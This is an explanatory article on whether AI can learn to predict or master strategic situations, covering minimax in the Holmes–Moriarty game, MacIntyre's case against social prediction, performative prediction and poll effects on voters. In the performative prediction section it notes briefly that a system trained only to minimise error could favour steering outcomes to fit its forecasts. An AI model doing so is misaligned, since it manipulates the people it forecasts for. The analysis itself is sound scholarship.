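# Are strategic situations predictable enough for AI to master by learning?

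## What it means to predict or to master a strategic situation

A strategic situation is one in which each party's best action depends on what the others do, and the others know it. Examples include chess, auctions, wage negotiations, election campaigns and wars. A general deciding where to attack faces an opponent who is trying to anticipate the attack, while a farmer deciding when to plant faces weather that doesn't depend on the farmer's plans. Game theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with strategic situations, took its modern form in 1944, when the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Machine learning was applied to these situations later and takes a different approach, in which systems improve by finding patterns in data or by practice. Such systems have overtaken the best human players in chess,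 Go and poker.

Writers disagree about whether that success carries over to politics, markets and war. Several think it will carry over little or not at all, because the people in those domains respond to whoever is trying to predict them.

### The claim

In its strongest form, the claim is roughly that a learned system generalises from past cases to similar new ones, but in a strategic situation the new cases are different because the other parties see or guess what the system is doing and change their behaviour. They have a reason to break any pattern the system has found. More data and computing power improve predictions of how people behaved before the system arrived, but not of how they will respond to it. A very capable system's advantage over a merely competent person should therefore shrink as the situation becomes more strategic, and an AI far better than people at engineering might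 be only a little better at outmanoeuvring them. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, use a version of this argument against the scenario in which humanity loses control to AI, and Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, uses another against the expectation of easy military victories.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) rejects the view that a good enough system could also model how people adapt to being predicted, as one more fact about people. The paper argues that large-scale deployment of capable AI creates combinations of actors that have never existed, so there is no record of them to learn from. It adds that a prediction made in a strategic environment is an intervention in that environment, and historical data cannot contain its effects.

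Scholars of business strategy have different doubts, which *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) presents alongside the opposing theory. Some appeal to Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can assign probabilities. Others argue that executives see opportunities through analogies and frames that come before any data, or that executive judgement rests on tacit knowledge that only people who have lived inside organisations have. These doubts concern what a machine can access, so if they are valid, they apply even when no opponent is trying to defeat it.

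### Four obstacles

The word "unpredictable" covers several difficulties with different causes, and much of the argument about AI and strategy slides from one to another.

One is reactivity, the tendency of people or organisations to change their behaviour in response to a prediction about them or to actions based on it. A respected forecast that a bank will fail can start the run that makes it fail, and a forecast of heavy traffic on a road can lead drivers to avoid it, leaving it empty. People can react in these ways without being hostile to the forecaster or even knowing who the forecaster is.

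Opponents who conceal their plans or act at random pose a separate difficulty, which arises even if the forecast is never published. *Analytic Abduction* (2026), on the analysis of hidden causes, contrasts an adversary with a disease outbreak. The way a disease spreads may be hard to discern, but the disease does not try to mislead the analyst, whereas an adversary chooses its behaviour partly for what the analyst will see. It may imitate a third party's known habits so that the countermeasures fit the wrong enemy, or it may behave in a way that fits no explanation well, so that the analyst keeps putting off a decision. Randomness is a greater obstacle than concealment because there is no plan to discover, as when a footballer taking a penalty picks a side of the goal by chance at the end of the run-up.

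Small errors also grow over time, even in systems where nobody is making decisions. Weather forecasts stop being useful after a couple of weeks because tiny differences in today's atmosphere become large differences later. A forecast or plan therefore has a useful horizon, measured in time or number of decisions, and extending it a little can take much more skill.

Finally, there are few real conflicts to learn from, and nobody can replay them. A chess program can play millions of games against itself, but there have been only a few dozen great-power wars, nearly all fought with different weapons, and no one can rerun the summer of 1914 with one telegram changed. This limits the evidence available to a learner, but it doesn't show that the events follow no regularity. Total eclipses are rare in any one town, yet astronomers predict them to the second because they have laws to go on. In *Artificial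 Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (2026), the lawyer Joel Brenner relies heavily on missing and corrupted data in arguing that AI will not end surprise.

Some of these obstacles affect people as well as machines, so it matters which one is at work. A human general has the same few wars to learn from and faces the same growing errors. Whether people learn more from a few examples than a learned system does has to be tested case by case.

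### MacIntyre's argument

The best-known philosophical version of the claim, in Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981), predates all of these AI systems. MacIntyre argued that managers and officials lack the expertise on which they base their authority. To steer an organisation by expertise, they would need law-like generalisations of the form "if this happens, that will follow", and he thought the social sciences had none. Social science findings remain accepted despite known counter-examples, and nobody can state exactly the conditions under which they hold.

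In Chapter 8, MacIntyre traces this to four sources of unpredictability in social life. One is radically new ideas. To use Karl Popper's example, nobody could have predicted the invention of the wheel, because describing a wheel in the prediction would have amounted to inventing it. Another is that people cannot predict choices they have not yet made, so they cannot fully predict anyone whom those choices will affect. A third is pure accident, such as the molehill that killed William III. The remaining source is the resemblance of social life to a game.

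To predict your move, I must predict what you predict about mine, which includes what you predict about my prediction of yours, and so on, while each of us tries to stay unpredictable. Every player also gains by keeping certain others misinformed, and a successful deception usually fools outside observers too. MacIntyre infers that losers should be easier to predict than winners.

He concedes that both of these problems might be overcome. His argument depends more on a third point, that it is often unclear which game is being played. MacIntyre imagines an employer and a union negotiating a long-term contract with government representatives in the room. This appears to be one game with three players, but several transactions are going on among the same people at once. Some of the union leaders are about to retire and would like well-paid jobs with the employer or the government. The employer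 also wants a different government contract, and one of the officials is considering running for office in a district where the labour vote is crucial. A player may answer a good move in one transaction with a move in another.

Even the list of players and pieces may not be fixed. MacIntyre notes that a moderately good player can win a board game of the Battle of Gettysburg from the Confederate side, although Robert E. Lee, surely the better general, lost the real battle. The player knows from the start which units will take part, on what ground and for how long, while Lee did not know that he was about to fight the Battle of Gettysburg. Similarly, Jeffrey Milstein and William Mitchell's 1968 computer simulation of the Vietnam War went wrong at the Tet offensive. They wondered how to include the factors that had led to Tet, and MacIntyre replied that no complete list of factors exists at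 the start of such a war.

This is a serious argument against forecasting a war as one forecasts an eclipse, but a much weaker one against the idea that one side can be better at war than the other. Lee's opponent, George Meade, did not know what battle was coming either, and he won it. MacIntyre also allows that daily schedules, statistical regularities and known causes make much of social life predictable, and he does not claim to have proved that the rest must stay unpredictable. He thinks computers that pursue goals and compete with one another are possible, and concludes that all four sources of unpredictability would affect them as they affect people. So the argument applies to any agent that has to live among other agents, and it gives humans no special advantage over computers.

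Other philosophers had objected to an earlier version, *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972), which concluded that the hope of scientific explanation in the social sciences was bound to fail. Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, rejected the position that there could never be any social science. Taylor (1972), in *A Response to MacIntyre*, accepted much of the earlier version but explained the unpredictability differently, arguing that human events consist partly of how the people in them interpret what they are doing.

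### Holmes and Moriarty

Morgenstern described the regress in a 1928 book on economic forecasting, half a century before *After Virtue*. He illustrated it with Arthur Conan Doyle's story "The Final Problem", and he and von Neumann later solved the example.

Sherlock Holmes is running from Professor Moriarty. He boards a train from London to Dover, where he can cross to the Continent, and as it pulls out he sees Moriarty on the platform. Holmes assumes, correctly, that Moriarty will hire a special train and come after him. The only stop on the way is Canterbury. Each man has to choose a station without knowing the other's choice, and if they choose the same one, Moriarty kills Holmes.

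Suppose Holmes plans to ride through to Dover. If Moriarty works this out, he will go to Dover too, so Holmes should get off at Canterbury. If Moriarty foresees that, he will stop at Canterbury, so Holmes should stay on to Dover, and the reasoning starts over.

Thinking harder does not break the circle, because extra steps of reasoning help a player only if they fit the number the opponent takes. Some theorists describe real players by how many of these steps they take. *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2020) describes one such model, level-k, in which a level-0 player chooses without considering the opponent at all. A player at any higher level makes the best response to an opponent one level below, meaning the action that gives the best result against what that opponent does. Suppose a level-0 Holmes rides to Dover. A level-1 Moriarty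 goes to Dover and catches him. A level-2 Holmes gets off at Canterbury and escapes a level-1 Moriarty, but a level-3 Moriarty is waiting there. A level-5 Moriarty expects a level-4 Holmes, who would ride on to Dover, so he goes there and misses the level-2 Holmes.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave up on guessing the station and asked what each man could secure. They put numbers on the four outcomes, here from Moriarty's side:

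| | Holmes rides to Dover | Holmes gets off at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| **Moriarty goes to Dover** | 100 | 0 |
| **Moriarty stops at Canterbury** | −50 | 100 |

Moriarty gets 100 if he catches Holmes at either station, −50 if Holmes escapes to the Continent, and 0 if Holmes evades him but remains in England. Holmes's payoffs are the same numbers with the signs reversed, so this is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss.

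Now let Moriarty use a mixed strategy, a plan that chooses among actions at random with set probabilities. Say he goes to Dover with probability q. His average payoff is then:

- if Holmes rides to Dover, 100q − 50(1 − q) = 150q − 50
- if Holmes gets off at Canterbury, 0q + 100(1 − q) = 100 − 100q

The first line rises with q and the second falls. Moriarty can count only on the smaller of the two, which is largest where the lines cross. Setting 150q − 50 = 100 − 100q gives q = 0.6. If he goes to Dover six times in ten, Moriarty averages 40 whatever Holmes does. He could count on an average of only 25 by tossing a fair coin, and on nothing by always going to Dover.

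Holmes can do the same calculation. If he rides to Dover with probability p, Moriarty averages 100p by going to Dover and −50p + 100(1 − p) = 100 − 150p by stopping at Canterbury. These are equal at p = 0.4, where both are again 40. Holmes can therefore keep Moriarty's average from exceeding 40. Since Moriarty can also guarantee himself an average of at least 40, the value of the game is 40.

The two figures meet because of a general result, the minimax theorem, which von Neumann published in 1928. Theorem of the Day's *Von Neumann's Minimax Theorem* states that in any finite two-player zero-sum game, the highest average gain one player can guarantee equals the lowest limit the other can put on their average loss, and each player has a mixed strategy that achieves it. Such a pair of strategies is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating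 alone.

Neither man can predict the other's choice. Even if Holmes knows for certain that Moriarty is using odds of 0.6 and 0.4, this doesn't help him, because he loses 40 on average at either station. Yet each man has a best plan that guarantees him a certain average result. The regress stops because neither plan depends on a guess about the other man.

The guarantee is about average results, though, and Holmes makes the journey only once. If both men play their best, Moriarty catches Holmes 48% of the time. Holmes reaches the Continent 16% of the time, and in the other 36% he gets off at Canterbury while Moriarty rides on, as in Conan Doyle's story. Von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked in a footnote that Holmes is "as good as 48% dead" when the train leaves. Carter (1988), in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, objected that this confuses the odds before the journey with its result. Holmes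 will end up alive or dead, and he would be well advised to insist on playing the game out. Carter is right, and the point matters more for a war than for a long evening of cards, because a war is fought only once and its result may be far from the average.

The uneven odds limit how much Moriarty can gain by adapting to Holmes's strategy. Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* notes that they give Holmes a 52% chance of survival, against 50% if both men toss fair coins. By the payoffs in the table, however, Holmes would do better if both tossed coins, since Moriarty would then average only 37.5, compared with 40 in equilibrium. But if Holmes tosses a fair coin, Moriarty can raise his average to 50 by always going to Dover. A strategy's exploitability is how much more it loses than equilibrium play against the opponent best suited to beat it. Holmes's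 coin toss has an exploitability of 10, the difference between 50 and 40, while always riding to Dover has an exploitability of 60.

### What the solution takes for granted

The minimax theorem applies only to two players with opposed interests in a known game. Most of politics and commerce is general-sum, meaning that the players' interests partly conflict and partly agree. General-sum games also have Nash equilibria, but often several, and a player who follows one equilibrium is guaranteed nothing if the others follow another. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right, but a driver who keeps left because that is an equilibrium may still crash if the other keeps right.

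The payoffs also have to be right. Suppose Holmes's escape to the Continent is worth −100 to Moriarty instead of −50. Moriarty's best probability of going to Dover rises to 2/3, which guarantees him an average payoff of about 33, while the old probability of 0.6 guarantees only 20. No choice of probabilities accounts for the possibility that Holmes jumps off between stations. This is MacIntyre's worry about which game is being played, and the theorem does not address it.

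Where the rules are known, a machine can find such a plan through reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward. In self-play, the system trains by playing against copies of itself. If each of two copies makes the best response to the other's latest choice, they will keep switching between Dover and Canterbury forever, as Holmes and Moriarty did in their reasoning. If each copy responds instead to the average of the other's past choices, the frequencies of their choices approach 0.6 and 0.4. Self-play also solves the shortage of examples, since the copies can play as often as the computer allows, but only where someone can write the rules into a simulator. That is easy for Canterbury and Dover and much harder for a coalition negotiation.

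### Three meanings of "master"

Saying that AI could master a strategic situation may mean that it could predict what the other participants will do next, that it could secure a good result whatever they do, or that it would do better than the best humans. People who argue about AI and strategy often prove or refute one of these claims and draw conclusions about another.

Moriarty's case shows that predicting a strategic situation and mastering it are different. His odds of 0.6 and 0.4 secure him an average of 40 without predicting anything about Holmes. If Holmes always went to Dover, Moriarty would still average 40, because these odds give the same result against anything Holmes does. An ordinary pursuer who had noticed the habit would go to Dover every time and score 100. So a perfectly secure player can do worse than an ordinary one who predicts well. The same holds in rock-paper-scissors,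 where a player who chooses each sign a third of the time can't be beaten on average but also can't win on average, even against a child who always plays rock.

To do better than humans, an AI doesn't need to predict reliably or win every time. Weisiger is right that in war even a perfect intelligence would lose a good deal of the time, because opponents learn to mix their strategies. But a casino can't predict a single spin of the roulette wheel and loses almost half of the bets its customers place on red, and it still makes money every year. Unpredictability would keep AI from gaining a great advantage only if, past some point, greater ability stopped improving the odds. Reactivity and concealment don't show that it does, since a player can have the better plan without knowing the opponent's next move. Growing errors and scarce examples are stronger evidence, because they might keep even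 the best possible strategist from doing much better than a good one. How much better is likely to differ between an election, a market and a war.

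## Election forecasts that change how people vote

Elections are a mild case of reactivity, because voters who respond to a forecast are seldom trying to defeat the forecaster. Some of the leading candidate's supporters may stay at home because the race looks won, or switch to the trailing candidate out of sympathy (an underdog effect). Other voters may back whoever is ahead (a bandwagon effect). People's responses to a forecast can therefore make it wrong or help it come true.

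In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton called the second case a self-fulfilling prophecy and gave a bank run as his example. In 1957, Karl Popper called any influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the legend in which a prophecy sets off the events it foretells. He and others saw this effect as a problem for social science. Palacio-Vera (2023) explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that a false theory may pass its test because people believed the prediction, and a correct one may fail because they reacted against it.

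Morgenstern had been more pessimistic in his 1928 book. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Prediction* (2023), he held that any economic forecast published with authority would change the economy and so invalidate itself. But a forecast can change the result and still be right, because it is wrong only if the new result differs from the one announced.

### A forecast that comes true after publication

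Two 1954 papers made this point precisely. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) dealt with prices, and a paper by Herbert Simon dealt with elections. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which change nothing because nobody hears them, from public ones. If a forecaster publicly predicts that a candidate will win a share P of the vote, and the candidate then wins a share R(P), the forecast is correct if P = R(P).

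Such a forecast exists whenever R is bounded and continuous, meaning that the result stays within fixed limits and a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump. The graph of R fits in a square, with the forecast along the bottom and the result up the side, both running from 0 to 100%. The forecast equals the result everywhere on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve of R starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. Because the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true.

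Take a candidate who would win 55% if nobody published a forecast, and suppose that predicting a dead heat would not change that. Each point above 50% in the published forecast costs the candidate 0.3 points, as some supporters relax and others feel sorry for the opponent:

R(P) = 0.55 − 0.3(P − 0.5)

A forecaster who announces the private figure of 55% will be wrong, because the candidate then gets 53.5%. Announcing 53.5% is also wrong, because the result is then about 54%. Setting the forecast P equal to the result it produces, R(P), gives 1.3P = 0.70, so P is about 53.8%. Announcing that forecast lowers the candidate's share by 1.2 points, and the forecast is still correct. If voters instead join the leader at the same rate, the minus sign in R(P) becomes a plus and the correct forecast is about 57.1%.

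A strong bandwagon effect can make several different forecasts correct. If voters swing sharply towards whichever side the forecast puts ahead, the curve may cross the diagonal three times, including once with each candidate winning comfortably. A forecaster who knew the curve could announce either candidate as the winner and be right every time, because the announcement would decide the result.

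### Objections to the proof

The proof shows that a correct forecast exists, but the forecaster still has to find it. Grunberg and Modigliani assumed a forecaster who knows R completely, including how far the public will believe the announcement. Palacio-Vera objects that this is a lot to know, and that the right forecast could exist without anyone discovering it. The size of the error from not knowing R depends on how strongly people respond to the forecast. If only half the voters in the example believe it, so that each point lowers the candidate's share by 0.15 points, then announcing 53.8% produces 54.4%, an error of 0.6 points, which is small for an election poll.

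Another objection is that Simon uses continuous variables, although votes come in whole numbers. This matters little in an electorate of millions, where the forecast can be right to within a rounding error, but it can matter a great deal in a committee. If the member with the casting vote always votes against the announced winner, no announcement of a winner can be correct. People already knew that published election forecasts sometimes come true, and Simon's proof adds that they can do so even when voters pay attention to them.

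When a forecast covers many quantities, continuity may not guarantee that a correct public prediction exists. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a whole economy of traders who exchange goods under uncertainty. Even if the economy was otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public prediction could fail to exist unless it used only a very narrow class of data. The 1954 result is therefore more reliable for a single vote share than for a detailed forecast that draws on everything the forecaster knows.

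The way people react also matters. Palacio-Vera models a population of "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. A driver who takes the road he expects to be emptier is a hermit, and a depositor who withdraws his money because he expects a bank run is a tracker. After each round in the model, people correct their expectations by a fraction of their last error.

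If hermits correct only part of the error each time, their swings shrink and the group settles at a level that depends on its members' incentives and not on their expectations. A forecaster who knows that level can publish it and will eventually be right, even if people only partly believe the announcement. If hermits correct the whole error each time, they swing back and forth forever, as when all the drivers abandon yesterday's crowded road for the other one.

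Trackers have no such level. Almost any outcome can sustain itself if they expect it, so a private forecast has no firm basis, but a public forecast comes true if everybody believes it. Palacio-Vera adds an odd case in which the forecaster knows that the outcome will be half of whatever figure they announce. If they announce seven eighths, the outcome will be seven sixteenths, so they can predict it correctly in private even though their public forecast is wrong. An electorate presumably contains both hermits, whose incentives a forecaster needs to know, and trackers, for whom it is more important that the forecaster is believed.

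### Performative prediction

Machine learning had mostly ignored the effect of predictions on outcomes. Its standard theory assumes that a model's predictions don't change the source of its data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) dropped that assumption. In one of its examples, a bank predicts that an applicant has a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

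Their main device is a map D, which takes the settings θ of a model and gives the distribution of data that appears once the model is in use. The loss ℓ(z; θ) is the penalty the model incurs on a data point z. There are then two different things a forecaster might want:

- A stable model has the lowest average loss on the data that it produces itself. In symbols, θ_S minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over θ, with z drawn from the fixed distribution D(θ_S). Retraining it on that data gives the same model back.
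- An optimal model has the lowest average loss when each candidate model is judged on the data that *it* would produce. Here θ_O minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) with z drawn from D(θ), so the data change along with the model.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. For a numerical example, suppose an event happens to 70% of one group and 30% of another, equally large group if the forecaster announces 50% for both. Each percentage point that a forecast moves away from 50% shifts the outcome by 0.2 points in the same direction. The stable forecasts are 75% and 25%, which exactly match the resulting rates. Yet the forecasts with the lowest average squared error are about 83% and 17%, even though the event then happens to about 77% and 23%. The squared error falls from 0.1875 to about 0.1833 because exaggerated forecasts make the events less uncertain. Hardt and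 Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. Training a system only to minimise its error would favour steering if the system could take its own influence into account.

A forecaster who doesn't know D can publish a model, collect the data that result, fit a new model to them, and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε, the sensitivity, is the most that the data distribution can shift per unit of change in the model. The number γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from its best setting, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

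In the election example, with squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 2 and ε is 0.3. Each round of retraining therefore reduces the error to 30% of its previous size, and the forecasts go from 55% to 53.5% to 53.95%, approaching 53.8%. If each point of forecast lead lowers the candidate's vote by 1.2 points instead of 0.3, a correct forecast still exists, at about 52.3%, but retraining moves away from it. A forecast of 55% leads to a vote of 49%, a forecast of 49% leads to 56.2%, and a forecast of 56.2% leads to 47.6%.

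This partly answers the objection that the forecaster must know R, since trial and error is enough below the threshold. But trial and error works only if people respond the same way each time and there are enough rounds. A lender with thousands of applications a month is in a much better position than someone forecasting a presidential election every four years. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) looks for ways to reach stability with few releases of a model.

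The theorem also covers people who respond strategically. Perdomo and colleagues apply it to loan applicants who change the information a bank's model uses, such as their number of open credit lines, to appear safer than they are. If applicants adjust little enough when the model changes, repeated retraining produces a model that fits their adjusted behavior. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, counts even deliberate attacks on a model's inputs as performative prediction.

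Beyond the threshold, there may be no stable model for retraining to converge to. Perdomo and colleagues describe an outcome that is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower, so retraining alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever. Such jumps occur in practice wherever somebody acts on a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, mention public schools in Wisconsin, where pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a set level get extra help, so their real chance jumps at that level. Even when a stable model exists, it may be too hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that once the response is somewhat stronger than the threshold, finding a stable model is PPAD-hard. This means it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in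 a general game, a problem that computer scientists expect has no fast general method.

Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by letting the forecaster randomise among several models, much as Moriarty randomises between stations. They use algorithms that keep regret low. Regret is how much better the learner would have done by sticking to the best single choice in hindsight. If average regret shrinks towards zero, a random draw from the models used along the way gets as close to stable as one likes, however people respond. In the case with the jump, the forecaster can switch at random between announcing one half and announcing slightly less. The outcome is then 0 or 1 equally often, and no single forecast would have fitted those outcomes noticeably better.

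This success is rather empty, since the forecaster has only learned to say "about fifty-fifty". *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs worse cases, in which the only stable model has the highest loss of any model when each is judged on the data it would produce. Some of these cases lie below the threshold, so retraining reliably converges on the worst model.

The same difficulty affects calibration, which means that events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster can always find calibrated public forecasts efficiently, even if people's response changes abruptly, provided that the forecasts affect only the outcomes and not the facts the forecaster starts from. The proof builds on methods for staying calibrated against an adversary. But Perdomo also shows that such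 forecasts may explain none of the variation in what happens. Suppose an event's probability always equals the announced one. Announcing 50% every time would be perfectly calibrated but uninformative, and announcing 100% every time would also be calibrated and never wrong. Morgenstern was therefore wrong that public forecasts must fail, but when people react to forecasts, a good record of accuracy may be little evidence of how much the forecaster understands.

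### How strongly voters respond

How much of this matters for elections depends on the size of the response, which researchers have tried to measure in several ways.

Polls seem to change which party some people support. In *How Election Polls Shape Voting Behaviour* (2017), Dahlgaard, Hansen and colleagues surveyed 3,011 Danes in January 2014 and randomly assigned most of them to read one of four invented newspaper articles. Each article reported a poll in which the Social Democrats, then at about 21%, had gained or lost five points, or the Conservatives, at about 4%, had gained or lost two. People who read that a party was gaining support were more likely to say they would vote for it than people who read that it was losing support. Reading that a party was losing support had no clear effect compared with reading no article. Rothschild and Malhotra, in *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling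 prophecies?*, found nearly the reverse when they told Americans how much support three policies had. People were less likely to back a policy after reading that few others supported it, but no more likely to after reading that many did. Published probabilities that the policies would pass had no effect. Both experiments recorded what people said straight after reading a single item, not how they voted after weeks of campaigning.

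The effect on turnout may matter more. A vote is worth the trouble mainly if it might decide the result, so a forecast that one side is nearly certain to win should keep people at home. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) argue in *Projecting Confidence* that win probabilities discourage voting more than projected vote shares do because they look more decisive. In one of their experiments, with 4,151 respondents, a projected vote share of 55% corresponded to an 87% chance of winning. Respondents shown the vote share expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote on average, while those shown the chance of winning expected 64.6%.

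In a later experiment, 1,171 people played an election game for money. Each player started with $15 and joined one of two teams for each of five rounds. Before each round, the players saw a forecast vote share and a forecast probability of winning, both in fact random, and decided whether to pay $1 to vote. Each member of the winning team gained $2, and each member of the losing team lost $2. A forecast probability 20 points above or below 50% lowered voting by 3.4%, and one 40 points above or below lowered it by 6.9%. The forecast vote share had no detectable effect.

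Westwood and colleagues suggest that forecasts could have influenced the 2016 presidential election. Forecasters had put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning at 70% to 99%, and she lost Michigan by 0.2% and Pennsylvania by 0.7%. The results of the game alone don't support this suggestion, because players on the favoured team showed no sign of responding differently from the others. If both sides stay at home equally, turnout falls but the winner remains the same. Their argument also relies on evidence that forecasts had a larger audience on the left, and that people in the survey experiment reacted more strongly when their own candidate was ahead.

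Studies of real elections have found different effects on turnout. Westwood and colleagues cite work by Rebecca Morton and colleagues on French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after exit polls came out. In Swiss referendums, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues, in *Polls, the Press, and Political Participation*, found that close polls raised turnout more where newspapers reported them most. But *One in a Million*, a field experiment during the 2010 elections for US state governors, showed voters polls that indicated either a close race or a comfortable one, and the polls changed their beliefs about how close the election was but not their turnout. A much larger trial in 2014 also found little relationship between perceived closeness and turnout. Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024), in *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness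 Increase Turnout*, found that turnout did rise, and criticised some earlier trials for comparing messages that differed in more than closeness.

Voters also do not respond to polls as game theory predicts. In equilibrium, a poll should make the majority's supporters less likely to vote, because each relies on the others to do so, and the minority's supporters more likely to vote. Participants in the laboratory elections in *On public Opinion Polls* did not behave this way, partly because they overestimated their chance of casting the deciding vote. In *Swaying the Public*, Yang, Cai and colleagues ran a live forecasting site for 1,327 people during the 2022 US midterms and found that it slightly increased their intention to take part, though the study did not measure whether they voted.

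Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how conclusive the information was. An exit poll leaves little doubt about who won, whereas one more poll during a campaign leaves most people about as unsure as before. If so, ordinary forecasts change the result only slightly, perhaps by a point or two of vote share at most. It should then be possible to publish a forecast that stays correct after voters react to it, and that forecast should be close to the one that would be correct if kept private.

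In a tight race, though, a point or two can make a large difference to the *probability* of winning. Suppose a candidate is heading for 52% of the vote, and the polls are uncertain enough to make the chance of victory 90%. Suppose also, as a deliberately extreme case, that only this candidate's supporters react to the forecast, and that they react as much as the players in the game did. Publishing 90% then lowers their turnout by 6.9%, which cuts the candidate's expected share to 50.2% and the real chance of winning to about 55%. If the response is proportional and polling errors follow the usual bell curve, a published forecast of about 73% would match the real chance of winning. A forecast can therefore still be correct when voters react to it this way, but it has to be less confident.

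Voters would respond the same way to a pollster and an AI system that they trusted equally. If people came to trust AI forecasts more, however, they might react more strongly, and a better forecaster would then find the result harder to predict than a worse one would. This difficulty arises only if the forecast is public. Rothschild and Malhotra report that the American election forecaster Nate Silver said he might stop publishing forecasts if they were influencing elections. A campaign has no reason to publish its own forecast. It can use the forecast privately to decide where to send canvassers, and the resulting change in turnout is what it wanted, at least until the other campaign works out what it is doing.

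## Two rational players trying to learn each other's behaviour

Once the other campaign has a forecaster too, each side is predicting an opponent who is trying to predict it. Economists study this problem in repeated games, where the same players face the same situation repeatedly and see what everyone did each time. Each player gets a long record of this particular opponent, which a single election or war doesn't provide, so if rational players still can't learn to predict each other, the reason isn't a lack of examples.

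The first general result was encouraging. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studied players who start with beliefs about one another's strategies, where a strategy is a complete plan for what to do after every possible history of play. After each round they update by Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of the strategies that made the observed actions likely. If a player's beliefs are compatible with what the others are doing, the player's forecasts eventually become accurate, meaning that they give the right probabilities, such as 50% for each action when an opponent chooses between two by tossing a fair coin. Players who also maximise their expected payoffs must then end up in a Nash equilibrium, since each is making a best response to an accurate picture of the others.

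The "grain of truth" condition on beliefs requires the player to give the opponent's actual strategy a probability above zero. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose a player is 99% sure that the opponent is tossing a fair coin and gives the remaining 1% to the opponent always showing heads. After seven heads in a row, the probability of "always heads" rises to 56%, and after ten it reaches 91%. If the player had started it at zero, it would have stayed at zero no matter how many heads appeared.

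A player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give some positive probability to what is actually true. This is easy when the player is learning about a coin but much harder when learning about a person, because a person's strategy includes how they will react to attempts to learn it.

### Ice creams and milk shakes

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, asked what happens if nobody assumes that the players start with suitable beliefs. In their example, A and B play matching pennies once a day for treats:

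| | B shows heads | B shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **A shows heads** | B buys A an ice cream | A buys B a coke |
| **A shows tails** | A buys B a bag of chips | B buys A a milk shake |

A wants the coins to match and B wants them to differ. Each knows how much they like the treats but not how much the other likes them. We assume for now that neither thinks beyond the next day.

For ten days B has alternated between tails and heads, ending with heads. A therefore expects tails on the eleventh day and decides to show tails. But if B is also a good forecaster, B expects A to act on that forecast and shows heads instead, which makes the forecast wrong.

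When both players choose a definite side, one of them loses, and that player would have chosen differently with a good forecast. So however clever they are, both can forecast well only if at least one of them randomises, as Holmes and Moriarty do.

A rational player randomises only if the two actions have exactly the same expected payoff, and otherwise takes the better one. Suppose B's private tastes make heads and tails equally attractive when A's chance of showing heads is 52.5%. If B forecasts 52.4%, B shows heads for certain, and if B forecasts 52.6%, B shows tails for certain. B bases the forecast on initial beliefs and the record of play. Only finitely many records are possible by any given day, so B could have reached only finitely many forecasts. Because B's tastes could lie anywhere in a continuous range, the probability that one of those forecasts falls exactly on B's point of indifference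 is zero. The same is true of A, so neither player randomises, and every day at least one of them forecasts badly.

Holmes and Moriarty escape this difficulty because they know each other's payoffs and can calculate the equilibrium odds before the train leaves.

### The theorem and its assumptions

The economist James Jordan used this kind of argument for short-sighted players in 1993. Foster and Young extended it to players who plan ahead, whatever their learning rule. These players are harder to analyse because they might settle into an intricate but predictable pattern without randomising.

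The proof rules this out roughly as follows. Each player can average about zero by tossing a coin every day, and one player's gains are nearly the other's losses, so if both forecast well, neither can expect to earn much more than zero. But if either player were nearly certain to show one side, the other would foresee it and gain more than that. So both must randomise for many days in a row. That requires each to be indifferent between, for example, showing heads on all those days and showing tails on all of them. The tastes that produce such exact indifference again have probability zero.

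The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- Two players have a finite number of actions each, in a game close to zero-sum in which every equilibrium requires both players to use all their actions.
- Before play begins, chance adds a small amount to each payoff, once and for all. Each player knows the range of these amounts but sees only their own payoffs.
- Both players maximise their expected payoffs exactly. They may care about the future to any degree, provided they care somewhat less about it than about the present.
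- They learn about each other only from the actions they observe.

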